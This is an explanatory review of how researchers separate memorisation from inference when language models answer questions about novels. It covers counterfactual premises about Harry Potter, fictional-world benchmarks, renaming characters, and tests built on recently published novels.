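The situations are scenes from the book, new scenes in the book's world, or scenes in a different setting. A model may have memorised what a character did in a scene from the book, but it has to work out what the character would do in a new one. The main test has 1,754 items about 25 characters from *Harry Potter*, *Anna Karenina*, *Don Quixote*, *The Count of Monte Cristo* and Benjamin Franklin's autobiography.

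Song and colleagues tested six models, including two they had trained on similar items from other books. Each model answered with six kinds of context, ranging from only the character's name and the chapter to summaries, retrieved passages or a description of the arc up to that point. One of the six models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also scored the answers from 1 to 100 against reference answers.

All six models scored highest with the arc, by 2.2 to 8.4 points over the best alternative kind of help. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, scored 52.4 with no help, 57.7 with the best alternative and 62.4 with the arc. Its advantage with the arc over the best alternative was 0.5 points on scenes from the book, 5.2 on new scenes in the book's world and 7.7 on scenes set elsewhere.

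The scores without help show a similar divide. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average across the four measures that make up the score was about 58 on scenes from the book, 50 on new scenes in the book's world and 49 on scenes set elsewhere. Memory of the original scenes would explain this pattern, but those scenes may also be easier because they leave the character fewer reasonable choices.

Most of the arc's benefit came from a small amount of information. Song and colleagues cut the description down to the name of each psychological dimension and the character's current phase, which made it about forty times shorter. On every measure, two models without the special training, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-32B, scored within 2.6 points of their results with the full arc. As with GPT-4o, the models did much better when the prompt stated where the character was in the story and what followed from it. But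 the notes about time and presence that had helped GPT-4o so much hardly mattered here, since knowing that an event is in the past doesn't tell a model how it changed someone. With the notes, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 52.1, about the same as with no help.

The arc's advantage is a flawed measure of missing inference because the same set of AI models produced both the arcs and the reference answers. The arc therefore also gives a model information about which interpretation of the character the judge will reward. At least two human annotators had to accept each arc in the main test. In a smaller blind study of 15 items about Ron, readers found all the reference answers defensible. They preferred the answer written with the arc in 7 of the 11 cases where a majority agreed, which is too few to establish that the arc produces better portrayals.

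Song and colleagues also checked whether memorisation could explain the arc's advantage. The advantage was smallest for *Harry Potter*, the best-known book, at 3.0 points, compared with 5.6 for *Anna Karenina* and 5.1 for *Don Quixote*. If the models did well only because they knew famous books, it should have been largest for *Harry Potter*. For every model, the advantage was also larger on two less popular Victorian novels, *He Knew He Was Right* and *The Odd Women*, than on the main test, although nobody had checked the arcs for those two by hand.

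This is good evidence that knowing a famous book doesn't produce the advantage. The answers about *Harry Potter* may still draw on memory, and if anything this result suggests that they do. The arc may add less for Harry because the models have already stored a great deal about how he changes. But differences in the quality of the arcs or the difficulty of the questions could also explain a gap of two or three points between books.

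### Reasoning from a counterfactual premise

A more direct way to separate inference from recall is to change a fact so that the memorised answer is wrong. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) popularised this approach by changing a rule in each of eleven tasks, such as arithmetic, programming and chess. In base nine, for instance, 27 + 62 is 100, not 89. In the chess task, the knights and bishops swapped starting squares. GPT-4 and other models of the time usually did better than chance on the altered tasks but consistently worse than on the familiar versions. This suggests that part of their ordinary performance depended on methods that worked only under the usual rules.

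The equivalent in a novel is an altered event, as in this question: "Assume that Professor Snape, not Professor McGonagall, gave Harry the Nimbus 2000, and that everything else stays the same. In his first Quidditch match, does Harry play against the house that the giver heads?"

1. Accept that Snape gave Harry the broom.
2. Recall that Snape heads Slytherin.
3. Recall that Harry's first match is against Slytherin.
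4. Conclude that the answer is yes.

In the novel, the answer is no, because McGonagall heads Harry's house. The model has to ignore one memorised fact while using two others. This differs from finding a contradiction planted in a story, where the prompt contains all the necessary information.

Without an instruction to assume the altered event, a model may be right to correct it. Ahn and colleagues tested for such corrections by asking a model playing Harry Potter on his first day at school how he became a Slytherin. The correct response was that he had joined Gryffindor. A tester can ask the model to correct an altered event in one conversation and to assume it in another, since a model that always corrects such events or always accepts them will fail one of the two tests.

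Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, studied this combination of premise and memory. Their example is "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer "Italy", a model must ignore its memory that Paris is in France but keep its memory that the tower is in Paris. The researchers gave models a premise about cause and effect, then asked whether one event causes another. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

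| Relation of the premise to memory | Premise | Does this follow? | Accuracy without extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Heavy rain causes flooding | Heavy rain damages infrastructure | 90% or more |
| Adds something | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables | Heavy rain improves Timmy's health | 60–75% |
| Contradicts | Heavy rain makes deserts expand | Heavy rain helps cacti to grow | About 50% |
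| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Heavy rain leads to flooding | High, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 |

The models were GPT-4o, with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and GPT-5. Training GPT-4o on 160 examples raised its accuracy to about 90% when the premise added to what the model had memorised, but helped only slightly when the premise contradicted it.

The scores for contradictory premises may understate what the models could do, because some of the questions have no clear answer. Even if heavy rain made deserts expand, it could still rot the cacti. The prompt also invited the models to extrapolate beyond the premise, which gave them a reason to bring in other facts. The Eiffel Tower question has a milder version of the same problem, because Gustave Eiffel might never have built a tower in Paris if the city had always been Italian. That is why the *Harry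 Potter* question specifies that everything else stays the same. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, so newer models may do better.

Training a model to follow premises can make it follow irrelevant ones too. Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an artificial network of facts, in which each question required following two links. They then trained the models on premises that changed the first link, the second link or something irrelevant. The models soon learned to repeat whatever name appeared in the premise, and they never became good at ignoring irrelevant premises. When the researchers instead mixed such questions into the original training, accuracy approached 100% on all three types, so the difficulty came from how the models had learned, not from a basic limit on their abilities.

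The same three types help catch this shortcut in a test based on *Harry Potter*. Each premise below comes with the question "Which house does the person who gave Harry the Nimbus 2000 head?"

| Premise | Correct answer | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Professor Flitwick gave Harry the Nimbus 2000 | Ravenclaw | Replace the giver, then recall which house Flitwick heads |
| Professor McGonagall heads Ravenclaw | Ravenclaw | Recall the giver, then replace her house |
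| Professor Sprout heads Ravenclaw | Gryffindor | Notice that the premise makes no difference |

A model that ignores every premise answers "Gryffindor" each time and gets only the Sprout question right. One that repeats any house it sees in the premise gets the McGonagall question right and the Sprout question wrong. As with the other kinds of question, the tester should first check that the model knows who gave Harry the broom and which teacher heads which house. A follow-up question about the premise, such as "Who gave Harry the broom in this version?", shows whether the model has understood it.

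### Questions set in known fictional worlds

Fiction can also provide premises that conflict with the real world. *KOR-Bench* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2024) includes 250 multiple-choice questions about 25 worlds from books, films, television and games, such as *Harry Potter* and *The Lord of the Rings*. The model receives a description of the world, about 4,600 characters long on average, and then a question whose answer in that world differs from the real-life answer.

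One question is about the most reliable way to preserve food for a long time. The options are refrigeration, heating, Iceburst Stone and burying it in soil. The correct answer is Iceburst Stone, because the description comes from *Attack on Titan*, a Japanese series set in a world without modern refrigerators, and includes the fact that the stone is extremely cold and good for preserving things. In real life the answer would be refrigeration.

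In 2024, GPT-4o got 92.0% of these questions right and chose the real-life answer 4.8% of the time. OpenAI's o1-preview got 92.8% right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 91.2%. Even the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 86.4%, so the questions were already too easy to distinguish between strong models.

Ma and colleagues call these questions counterfactual because the answers contradict real life, though not the fictional canon. A model that remembers *Attack on Titan* may choose Iceburst Stone without using the description, so a high score shows that the model can give answers that contradict real life, but not that it inferred them from the description.

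The researchers did try to limit the role of memory. If $R$ is the description, $K$ is what the model already knows and $A$ is the correct answer, they wanted questions for which

$$P(A \mid R, K) \approx P(A \mid R) \gg P(A \mid K).$$

The description should be enough to answer the question, while prior knowledge should add little to it and seldom be enough alone. A tester can't measure $P(A \mid R)$ directly, because there is no way to remove everything a model knows, but can estimate $P(A \mid K)$ by removing the description.

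Without the description, GPT-4o's score fell from 92.0% to 9.2%, and it chose the real-life answer 81.6% of the time. This is only weak evidence that memory wasn't enough, because the question about food never mentions *Attack on Titan*, so nothing indicated that the answer should fit that world.

Memory looks more important in a further experiment, where GPT-4o scored 60.4% when the prompt included three sample questions with answers but still no description. The samples may have revealed that the questions were about fiction, letting the model recall the right series. It could also have learned from them to avoid the realistic option. Choosing at random from the other three would give 33%, and an option with an invented name such as "Iceburst Stone" would stand out. With the same samples, Qwen2.5-72B scored 34.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 39.6%, so those models show less sign of recall.

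A better baseline would name the series in the question and leave out the description. It would also help if the description contradicted the canon, for example by saying that Iceburst Stone spoils food within a day and that burying food preserves it. Real-world knowledge, memory of the series and the description would then lead to three different answers.

### Stored answers to "what if" questions

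Fans have spent decades discussing what would have happened if Harry had joined Slytherin or if Snape had treated him kindly, and many have written whole novels about these scenarios. A model trained on these discussions could answer a "what if" question from memory, even though the canon doesn't contain the answer.

The results so far neither confirm this nor rule it out. The arc gives a small advantage for *Harry Potter*, as we would expect if models had stored many opinions about how Harry would behave in new situations. Song and colleagues mention fan wikis, online discussion and fan fiction as reasons for the series' large presence outside the books. But they did not trace any answer to a particular discussion, and memory of the novels alone could have the same effect. GPT-4o's 60.4% on the questions about fictional worlds is at most evidence that it recalls the canon, since those answers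 agree with the canon.

Open-ended questions carry the greatest risk of rewarding a model for repeating a fan theory. "What would have happened if Harry had joined Slytherin?" has no single correct answer, so a tester may accept the most popular theory. The risk is much lower for a question such as "If Snape had given Harry his broom, would Harry's first Quidditch match have been against the giver's house?" A fan might have imagined Snape giving Harry a broom, but would have had little reason to work out that consequence.

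A tester can reduce the risk further by picking the replacement at random from the characters who could have filled the role, which will usually produce a premise that fans haven't explored. Fans would be much less tempted to write a story in which Professor Sprout gives Harry the broom than one in which Snape does. Searching the web for the premise can also catch obvious cases, although finding no discussion doesn't prove that the training data contained none.

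Asking the same question under several premises also helps. If Flitwick, Sprout and Snape each give Harry the broom in separate conversations, and the model is asked each time which house the giver heads, the correct answers are Ravenclaw, Hufflepuff and Slytherin. A model that guesses at random among the four houses will get all three right only once in 64 attempts on average. Having memorised a story with one of these premises helps little, because the model still has to answer the other two.

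To find out whether stored answers affect the scores, the tester can compare premises that fans often discuss with randomly chosen ones. Questions in both sets should take the same number of steps and rely on facts the model has already recalled correctly. If the model does clearly better on the popular premises, it has probably stored some of the answers. With 100 questions in each set and scores near 80%, a difference of less than about 11 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The tester should also keep some premises private and draw new ones for each round of testing, because published questions can end up in later training data.

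## Renaming characters and places to weaken recall

A tester can also make a model's memory less useful by changing the names in a story before asking about it. A *fictitious version* of a text and its questions replaces the known names, and sometimes the known numbers, with invented ones. Suppose a "Professor Quenlow" sends the broom to a boy called "Edrin" in the broomstick scene. A model that reads the scene can still work out who sent the broom, but its memorised answer, "Professor McGonagall", is now wrong.

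Renaming has become a routine precaution. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025) renames the characters and places in a set of book summaries to keep the test fair for later models. The method works only when the prompt includes the text, because nobody could otherwise answer a question about a renamed character, such as who sent Edrin a broom. Renaming therefore measures how much memory helps a model to read a story, not how much of the story it has memorised.

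### Making the renamed copy

The tester first lists every expression that names a character or place, including surnames, nicknames and titles. Lord Voldemort, the villain of *Harry Potter*, is also called "You-Know-Who", "the Dark Lord" and "Tom Riddle". Automatic name-finding tools are a poor substitute. The one used in *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), a paper that trained models on text without names, missed 10–13% of the mentions.

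A renaming program should replace the longest names first, because replacing "Hermione" before "Hermione Granger" would leave the surname behind. Some surnames are also ordinary words, so a carelessly written rule for Sirius Black and Oliver Wood would also change black robes and wooden doors.

The replacements then have to keep whatever the questions depend on:

| In the novels | In a fictitious version | What has to stay the same |
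|---|---|---|
| Harry, Potter | Edrin, Talvick | Both names refer to one boy |
| Professor McGonagall | Professor Quenlow | She is a woman and heads the boy's house |
| Ron, Ginny and Mr. Weasley | Jorry, Senna and Mr. Brandle | They share a surname |
| Nimbus 2000, Firebolt | Corvane 40, Skyreave | The second broom is newer and faster |

Aliases are easy to get wrong. In *The Count of Monte Cristo*, Jiang and Ferraro replaced "the Count" with Nüxia and "Monte Cristo" with Mingxia, although both refer to the same man. They were right to give the hero's original name, Dantès, a separate replacement, because the other characters don't know that he and the Count are the same person. In *Harry Potter*, Scabbers the rat and the wizard he turns out to be need separate names for the same reason.

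Renaming characters makes some questions unanswerable because the name itself is the clue. In the second *Harry Potter* book, the letters of "Tom Marvolo Riddle" rearrange to "I am Lord Voldemort". In the sixth, the initials R.A.B. on a note are a clue to who wrote it. A tester could invent names that preserve the initials, but would probably have to drop questions about the anagram.

Numbers and dates need rules as well. Tighidet and colleagues wrote rules for each of their texts so that events stayed in order and totals still added up. For example, if a text reported fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers of injured and dead had to sum to the new total. They drew new numbers from a limited range around the old ones to avoid implausible values, such as a person living to 800.

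In *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026) give a good example of how to check questions after renaming. They renamed the characters in questions about *Empresses in the Palace*, a Chinese television drama in which characters disguise insults as politeness. A program confirmed that it could reverse every replacement, and two language models looked for inconsistencies without seeing the correct answers. The researchers corrected what they could and dropped the 17 questions, out of 525, that still had problems or depended on a name.

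### Whether a model still recognises the book

Renaming the characters won't hide *Harry Potter* if the text still mentions Hogwarts and Quidditch, so the tester has to replace the invented words too. Descriptions can also reveal who a character is, and they are harder to remove. *Knowledgeless Language Models* gives the example of "the 44th president of the world's most powerful country", which identifies Barack Obama without naming him. An orphan with a lightning-shaped scar who sleeps in a cupboard under the stairs is just as easy to identify. Tighidet and colleagues made some such descriptions vaguer, but a tester can't do that to the whole plot of a novel.

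The tester should therefore check whether the model can still name the book. Jiang and Ferraro did this with 200 passages, averaging about 312 words, from 11 television series, nine films and 20 novels. They replaced names with placeholders such as "P0", with names from the same culture (Sheldon becomes Andrew) or with names from another culture (Sheldon becomes Jie Zhang). The models named the correct source for the following percentages of passages.

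| Names in the passage | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 94% | 96% |
| Placeholders | 56% | 22% | 48% |
| Same culture | 56% | 52% | 58% |
| Another culture | 40% | 24% | 32% |

Names from another culture weakened recognition most in GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. Jiang and Ferraro conclude that the same is true of Llama, but the two-point difference there between these names and placeholders is too small to matter.

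None of the methods made the sources unrecognisable. GPT-4o still identified the sources of 40% of the passages when names were replaced with ones from another culture. In the tasks that followed, Jiang and Ferraro replaced only the main characters' names, although they note that there can be dozens of times as many minor names. A single missed name can reveal the source, as "Koothrappali" would in one of their sample passages, from *The Big Bang Theory*.

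Testing passages that contain no names also helps, because it shows how recognisable the remaining words are. *OWL* (2025), a study of whether models recognise novels in different languages, includes such passages alongside others with names intact or masked. A tester can then report separate scores for the passages the model recognised and those it didn't. Even when a model fails to name the book, memory of its wording or plot may still affect the score.

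### Six tasks with renamed characters

Jiang and Ferraro next measured how renaming affects understanding. They gave the main characters Chinese names in six existing tests:

- *Speaker:* identify who is speaking in dialogue from television series.
- *References:* work out which words in a film script refer to the same character.
- *Dialogue questions:* find the phrase in a scene from *Friends* that answers a question.
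- *Summary:* summarise a television episode.
- *Perpetrator:* find the words that refer to the criminal in episodes of the crime series *CSI*.
- *Personality:* choose the trait that best fits a character in a passage from a novel.

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | 78.2 → 32.0 | 61.4 → 31.9 | 60.8 → 29.7 |
| References | 58.3 → 49.6 | 56.7 → 48.3 | 47.4 → 34.6 |
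| Dialogue questions | 44.3 → 38.6 | 45.7 → 42.9 | 42.8 → 39.4 |
| Summary | 37.5 → 28.7 | 40.1 → 25.9 | 35.6 → 19.3 |
| Perpetrator | 50.1 → 32.9 | 48.3 → 34.7 | 45.1 → 29.8 |
| Personality | 56.0 → 52.0 | 62.0 → 46.0 | 44.0 → 40.0 |

Every score fell. The largest drop was GPT-4o's 46.2 points on identifying speakers, and the smallest was Llama's 2.8 points on the dialogue questions.

The tasks use different measures, so the sizes of the drops are only roughly comparable. The summary score counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary, so it will fall if the reference keeps the original names, even if the model has understood the episode perfectly. The personality scores are also less precise than they look. They are all even whole numbers, which suggests a sample of about 50 questions, and GPT-4o's drop of four points would then be a difference of only two questions.

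Three graduate students answered a sample of multiple-choice questions with the original names and then with the new ones. The two who had never watched the series went from 46.2% to 47.1% and from 60.7% to 58.0%. The third, who knew the series, went from 86.6% to 84.4%. None of them marked any question as impossible to answer after renaming. In a second check, they reviewed the renamed excerpts alongside the official answers and found no answer that the new names had made wrong or ambiguous.

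Jiang and Ferraro take this as evidence that the models' losses come from relying on verbatim memory. The check is weaker than it seems because the students had already seen every question with its original names and could have remembered their answers. Giving each version to different people would have been better. The third student's score is especially hard to interpret, since someone who knows the series and has just read the original scene can easily work out who the renamed characters are.

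The student who knew the series scored 26 to 40 points higher than the others on the original questions. Three people are too few for a precise estimate, but a gap that large suggests that knowing the characters helps a great deal, even when a reader is reasoning out the answers.

### Telling a model not to use its memory

An easier approach is to keep the names and tell the model not to rely on memory, as Jiang and Ferraro did when they instructed models to reason about the speakers. They tested two variations in the instruction's wording. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78.2% to 70.5% with one and 69.8% with the other. Llama and DeepSeek V3 also lost about 7 to 9 points, and the choice of wording made almost no difference.

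The instruction changed the models' answers, but we can't tell whether it reduced their use of memory. Both wordings asked for the final option alone, so the models couldn't write out the analysis that the instruction called for. They may have done worse because the request was awkward to follow. Renaming lowered GPT-4o's score by 5.5 to 6 times as much as the instruction did, so if the instruction did suppress memory, it left most of memory's effect in place.

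Jiang and Ferraro also combined the two methods. In their table of results, which covers six tasks and three models, adding the instruction to the renamed text lowered the score in 15 of 18 cases, by up to 6.1 points, and raised it in two, by at most 2.0 points. These results contradict their statement that the instruction partly restored the performance lost to renaming.

Telling a model about the name changes doesn't seem to help either. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, added a short or a long notice to three tests with GPT-4o mini and found no discernible benefit. Instructions are still worth including because they make clear which answer the tester wants when the text conflicts with the model's memory, but they aren't enough to show that the model has stopped using its memory.

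### A closely matched comparison

Tighidet and colleagues built *MemoReason*, the most closely matched comparison so far, though it uses Wikipedia articles instead of novels. They took the introductions to 100 articles on famous subjects and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every article and its questions by replacing the names and numbers. For example, an article about the Apollo programme keeps its sentences and structure but describes an invented space programme.

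Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, rules and questions, and 15 people checked them over about 200 hours. They had to correct almost half of the questions and answers. The invented names had to be pronounceable and absent from Wikipedia and web search results.

The main advantage of the design is that each question serves as its own control. Let $Y_i$ be a model's score on question $i$ with the original names and numbers, and let $\hat{Y}_i$ be its average score over the ten fictitious versions. The effect of the replacement on that question is

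$$\Delta_i = \hat{Y}_i - Y_i.$$

A model that correctly answers the original question and eight of its ten fictitious versions has $\Delta_i = 0.8 - 1 = -0.2$. Averaging $\Delta_i$ over all the questions gives the change in accuracy. Because each fictitious version is made from an original question, a drop can't be due to someone writing different, harder questions.

Some questions require the model to find a stated fact, calculate something, reason about time or make some other inference. Within each of these types, some answers change with the replacements and others don't. The remaining questions ask for information that isn't in the article, so the correct response is that the answer can't be determined. Tighidet and colleagues tested nine models, including these four.

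| Model | Original | Fictitious | Drop | Drop on reasoning questions whose answers change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67% | 92.30% | 3.37 | 7.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.25% | 85.91% | 1.34 | 6.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 80.92% | 75.61% | 5.31 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.25% | 76.88% | 1.37 | 6.6 |

The overall drops look small partly because they include questions on which replacement had little effect, such as those with no answer in the article. On reasoning questions whose answers change, every model lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points, and all nine drops were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also made few errors before replacement, so although its overall drop was only 3.37 points, it made 1.78 times as many errors afterwards.

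Tighidet and colleagues tested whether models got the fictitious reasoning questions wrong because they ignored the text and gave the real-world answer. Wrong answers matched the original ones at rates of only 1.0% to 3.2%, depending on the model.

These rates somewhat understate the problem because they are averaged over all the questions, and a question the model never got wrong counts as zero. Claude's rate was 2.0% over 300 questions, which is equivalent to copying the real-world answer every time it failed on six of them. With ten versions of each question, at most about 60 of its 325 wrong answers were copied, or 19%. The upper limits for the other models are lower. The conclusion that most failures were not simple copying therefore still holds, although copying may be more common than the published rates suggest.

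Renaming alone can miss part of the effect. On 400 questions whose answers stayed the same, Olmo 3 7B Instruct lost 3.8 points when only the names changed and 0.6 when only the numbers and dates changed. Qwen3.5 35B lost 1.7 points with new names and 4.5 with new numbers and dates. A tester working with *Harry Potter* might therefore want one version with new names, one with new numbers and one with both.

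Changing only some of the names and numbers can lower accuracy more than changing all of them. Accuracy was lowest when the researchers had replaced between 50% and 80% of them, and in six of the seven models tested it rose by 0.4 to 0.9 points at full replacement. Claude scored 91.88% at 80% replacement and 92.30% at 100%.

Tighidet and colleagues suggest that a partly renamed text creates *knowledge conflicts*, in which the prompt contradicts what the model has memorised about an unchanged name. If a passage keeps Hogwarts but gives its headmaster a new name, the model's memory of Dumbledore may interfere with its answers. The recoveries are too small to establish this, but they are a reason to rename minor characters as well as major ones.

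More reasoning didn't close the gap in accuracy between the original and renamed versions. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort, had a gap of 3.1 points at low effort, 4.35 at medium and 4.36 at high. Medium effort improved its accuracy on both versions, but by more on the original. The increase in the gap could be due to chance.

The models in this experiment were also instructed to use only the document. The gap remained, which is further evidence that such an instruction can't replace changing the text.

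### Why the drops differ so much

Renaming lowered accuracy by up to 46 points in Jiang and Ferraro's tests and by about 3 points in those of Tighidet and colleagues. The results probably differ mainly because the questions need different kinds of evidence. They don't show that models depend on memory fifteen times as much when they read fiction.

To identify a speaker, a model has to know what the possible speakers are like. Suppose a passage shows a pupil correcting a classmate's pronunciation of a spell, and the options are Harry, Ron and Hermione. Anyone who knows the series will choose Hermione, because she is the most studious of the three. This is a sensible inference from remembered facts about her character that doesn't require remembering the page. If the characters are renamed Edrin, Jorry and Calla, nobody can make that inference unless the passage describes them.

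In the speaker task, renaming therefore takes away both the model's memory of the script and its legitimate knowledge of the characters, so the 46-point drop measures the combined loss. The questions by Tighidet and colleagues don't have this problem, because the article contains everything needed to answer them, whatever the names. With those questions, the model mainly loses the benefit of familiarity.

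Other results from Jiang and Ferraro support this explanation. Their dialogue questions also have answers in the supplied text, and renaming lowered those scores by only 2.8 to 5.7 points. This is much closer to the Wikipedia results, even though the dialogue questions use the same kind of models and source text (*Friends*) as the speaker task. Model age is unlikely to explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 8B lost only 1.4 points on the Wikipedia questions despite being older than the Llama 3.3 70B that Jiang and Ferraro tested.

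Jiang and Ferraro tried to restore the missing knowledge by giving the models short descriptions of the characters, such as "responsible, caring, and organized" for Monica. This made little difference, perhaps because the descriptions were too vague to identify anyone from a few lines of dialogue, or because the models were poor at using them. The two students who didn't know the series scored 47% and 58% on renamed questions, so the excerpts probably contained some evidence that GPT-4o missed. The students' questions had four options, so guessing would score 25%. If the speaker task has a similar format, the models' scores of 30–32% are not far above guessing.

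The drama questions used by Kang and colleagues fall between these cases. The prompt includes the scene and the cast, but someone who knows the whole plot can more easily spot an insult behind a compliment. Renaming lowered four models' scores by 3.5 to 9.7 points. The score of a fifth model, which the researchers had trained on expert interpretations of the same drama, did not fall (63.4% before renaming and 64.1% after).

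One result fits this explanation less well. Deußer and colleagues replaced names with labels in RGB, a test in which models answer questions using retrieved documents, and scores fell by 22 to 47 points, even though the answers should have been in the prompt, as they were in the Wikipedia test. Renaming errors could be partly responsible, because the automatic tool that replaced the names found only slightly more than 91% of them. If it labels a person in the question but misses the same person in the document, the model can't connect the two. It is hard to know how much of the fall comes from such errors until somebody repeats the test with checked replacements.

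A test of reading should use questions that a person can answer from the renamed passage alone. "Who sent Edrin the broom?" is suitable if the passage includes the note signed by Professor Quenlow. "Which character would say this?" is suitable only if the prompt also describes the characters in enough detail, and the tester should confirm this with people who haven't read the books.

### Gender, culture and other clues in names

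Names also contain information that a reader can use without remembering the book. A shared surname shows that Ron and Ginny are related, and "Professor" separates teachers from pupils. Some names hint at the plot. "Lupin" comes from the Latin for "wolf", so an attentive reader may guess that Professor Lupin is a werewolf before the third book reveals it. If a renamed version calls him Professor Daskell and a model can no longer guess his secret, the cause may be the missing Latin clue rather than weaker recall.

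Renaming can easily change a character's gender by accident. Jiang and Ferraro say their names from another culture keep each character's gender, but elsewhere they label the list they give for *Friends* as gender-swapped. Monica becomes Bojing, and GPT-4's description of Bojing used "he". A model that relies on pronouns to follow a conversation could easily misidentify the speaker.

Changing the culture of the names may have a similar effect. Chinese names were often the best at preventing recognition, but they can seem out of place in an American sitcom, and a model may read the unusual combination less well. Same-culture names avoid this problem but leave the source easier to recognise. Renaming a little-known story in the same two ways can help separate the effects. If Chinese names also lower scores on that story, some of the drop on the famous one is not due to weaker recall.

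Placeholders remove clues about gender, family and culture, but they still need to distinguish one character from another. Deußer and colleagues compared several methods using GPT-4o mini and found that giving each name its own consistent replacement worked much better than replacing every name with the same marker. This is as expected, since "[REDACTED] gave [REDACTED] a broom" no longer shows who gave it to whom.

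Replacement names from other famous works are a poor choice because a model may already associate them with particular traits. In *WHODUNIT*, Gupta (2025) asked three OpenAI models to identify the culprits in classic mystery stories, sometimes after swapping the characters' names with one another or replacing them with names from *Harry Potter*, Hollywood or Bollywood. Swapping clearly lowered accuracy. The effect of famous names is less clear. According to the abstract, they were particularly harmful, but according to the results section, the models did better with them than with swapped names. Another reason to avoid famous names is that models tend to produce names from famous books when they are unsure, as Chang and colleagues' name-cloze results showed.

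Rare or invented replacement names have fewer associations, but a model may split them into more tokens and track them less reliably. How common the original names are seems to matter less, at least among famous subjects. Tighidet and colleagues found no clear relationship for Olmo 3 7B Think between how often an article's names appeared in the training data and how much the score fell after the names were replaced (correlation −0.10).

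It is safer to use several sets of replacement names, because any single set may have its own peculiarities. Kang and colleagues used two, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 61.8% with the original names, 56.7% with one new set and 59.8% with the other. The scores for the two new sets differ by 3.1 points, almost as much as the average drop of 3.5, so a tester who had used only one set could have reported a drop of either 5.1 points or 2.0.

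## Using unread novels, invented worlds and controlled training

A model may still recognise a famous novel after its characters are renamed, because the plot is unchanged. ∞Bench, a test of reading long texts, replaces the main names in its novels. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues found in *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) that GPT-4 Turbo could recognise the original novels from excerpts and identify the changed names.

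A tester can go further than renaming by using novels published after the model's training ended, inventing a world for the test, or choosing the training data. All three methods give the tester control over whether the test material was in the training data, but they take more work than renaming, and a model can still guess some of the answers.

### Novels the model has not read

Karpinska and colleagues called their test NoCha, short for "a novel challenge". They asked 23 people which recent novels they had already read, so that they didn't have to pay anyone to read a book. The readers then wrote pairs of claims about these novels. Each pair had a true claim and a false claim about the same event or character, with an explanation of the difference. The 1,001 pairs cover 67 books, of which 33 came out in 2023, 30 came out in 2024 and four are classics. A model received the whole book and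 one claim at a time, and a pair counted as correct only if the model judged both claims correctly.

One pair of claims on NoCha's website comes from the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. In the true claim, a character named Nusis can't work out what kind of portal a key opens, and in the false one she can. The "key" is really a cure for poisoning, so it doesn't open anything. A model has to connect the claim with that revelation, and general knowledge is little help.

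GPT-4o had the best score in 2024, with 55.8% of pairs correct, and no open-weight model beat the 25% expected from guessing. By February 2025, OpenAI's o1-preview had raised the best score to 67.4%, according to Pham and colleagues. People who had read the same books agreed with 148 of 152 labels (97.4%), but those labels were for single claims, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the scores on pairs. GPT-4o judged about 77% of single claims correctly, about 21 points below the readers. Both models are now old, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

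A correct label didn't always mean the model had understood the book. Three of the researchers checked the explanations for books they had read and found that 21.7% of GPT-4o's correct labels, and 65.9% of Gemini Flash 1.5's, came with a wrong explanation.

The six closed models also did much better on some genres than on others:

| Genre | Pairs correct | Average length of the books |
|---|---|---|
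| Historical (set before the Second World War) | 56.4% | 133,000 tokens |
| Contemporary | 46.8% | 115,000 tokens |
| Speculative (fantasy, science fiction, ghosts) | 38.8% | 148,000 tokens |

The models did significantly worse on speculative fiction than on historical or contemporary fiction. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that a realistic setting lets a model rely on what it already knows about the world, while a fantasy novel makes it learn new rules from the text. Speculative novels were also the longest, and readers may have found it easier to write difficult claims about them. The models did better on historical novels than on the shorter contemporary ones, which suggests that length isn't the whole explanation, but that difference was not statistically significant and the historical figure comes from at most 52 pairs per model.

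An unread novel used for comparison with *Harry Potter* should also be a fantasy, preferably one of similar length for readers of a similar age. Suppose a model gets 70% of pairs right for *Harry Potter* and 60% for unread contemporary novels. If fantasy is eight points harder for the model, as it was here, it would have scored about 52% on an unread fantasy novel. Memory would then add 18 points, rather than the ten suggested by the comparison with contemporary novels.

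A longer prompt can lower a model's score on the same claims. On 69 pairs of claims about short stories, Claude 3 Opus was right on 37.7% when the prompt contained the whole collection and 63.8% when it contained only the relevant story. A tester who wants to measure inference rather than the ability to search a long text can supply only the relevant chapters of both the famous novel and the unread one.

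The four classics allowed a small check on whether models did better on books they had probably trained on. The odds of a correct answer were 1.17 times as high for the new books as for the classics (95% confidence interval about 0.64 to 2.15). There was therefore no sign of an advantage for the classics, but four classics are too few to rule out a large effect in either direction.

### Why unread novels don't stay unread

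All the new novels in the original test came out by 2024. A model with a training cutoff in 2025 or later could have trained on any of them, or on reviews and summaries that reveal their plots. In November 2024, the NoCha project added 164 pairs of claims about 13 more books. The project keeps most of its claims private, so developers can't easily train on them, but it can't stop them from training on the novels.

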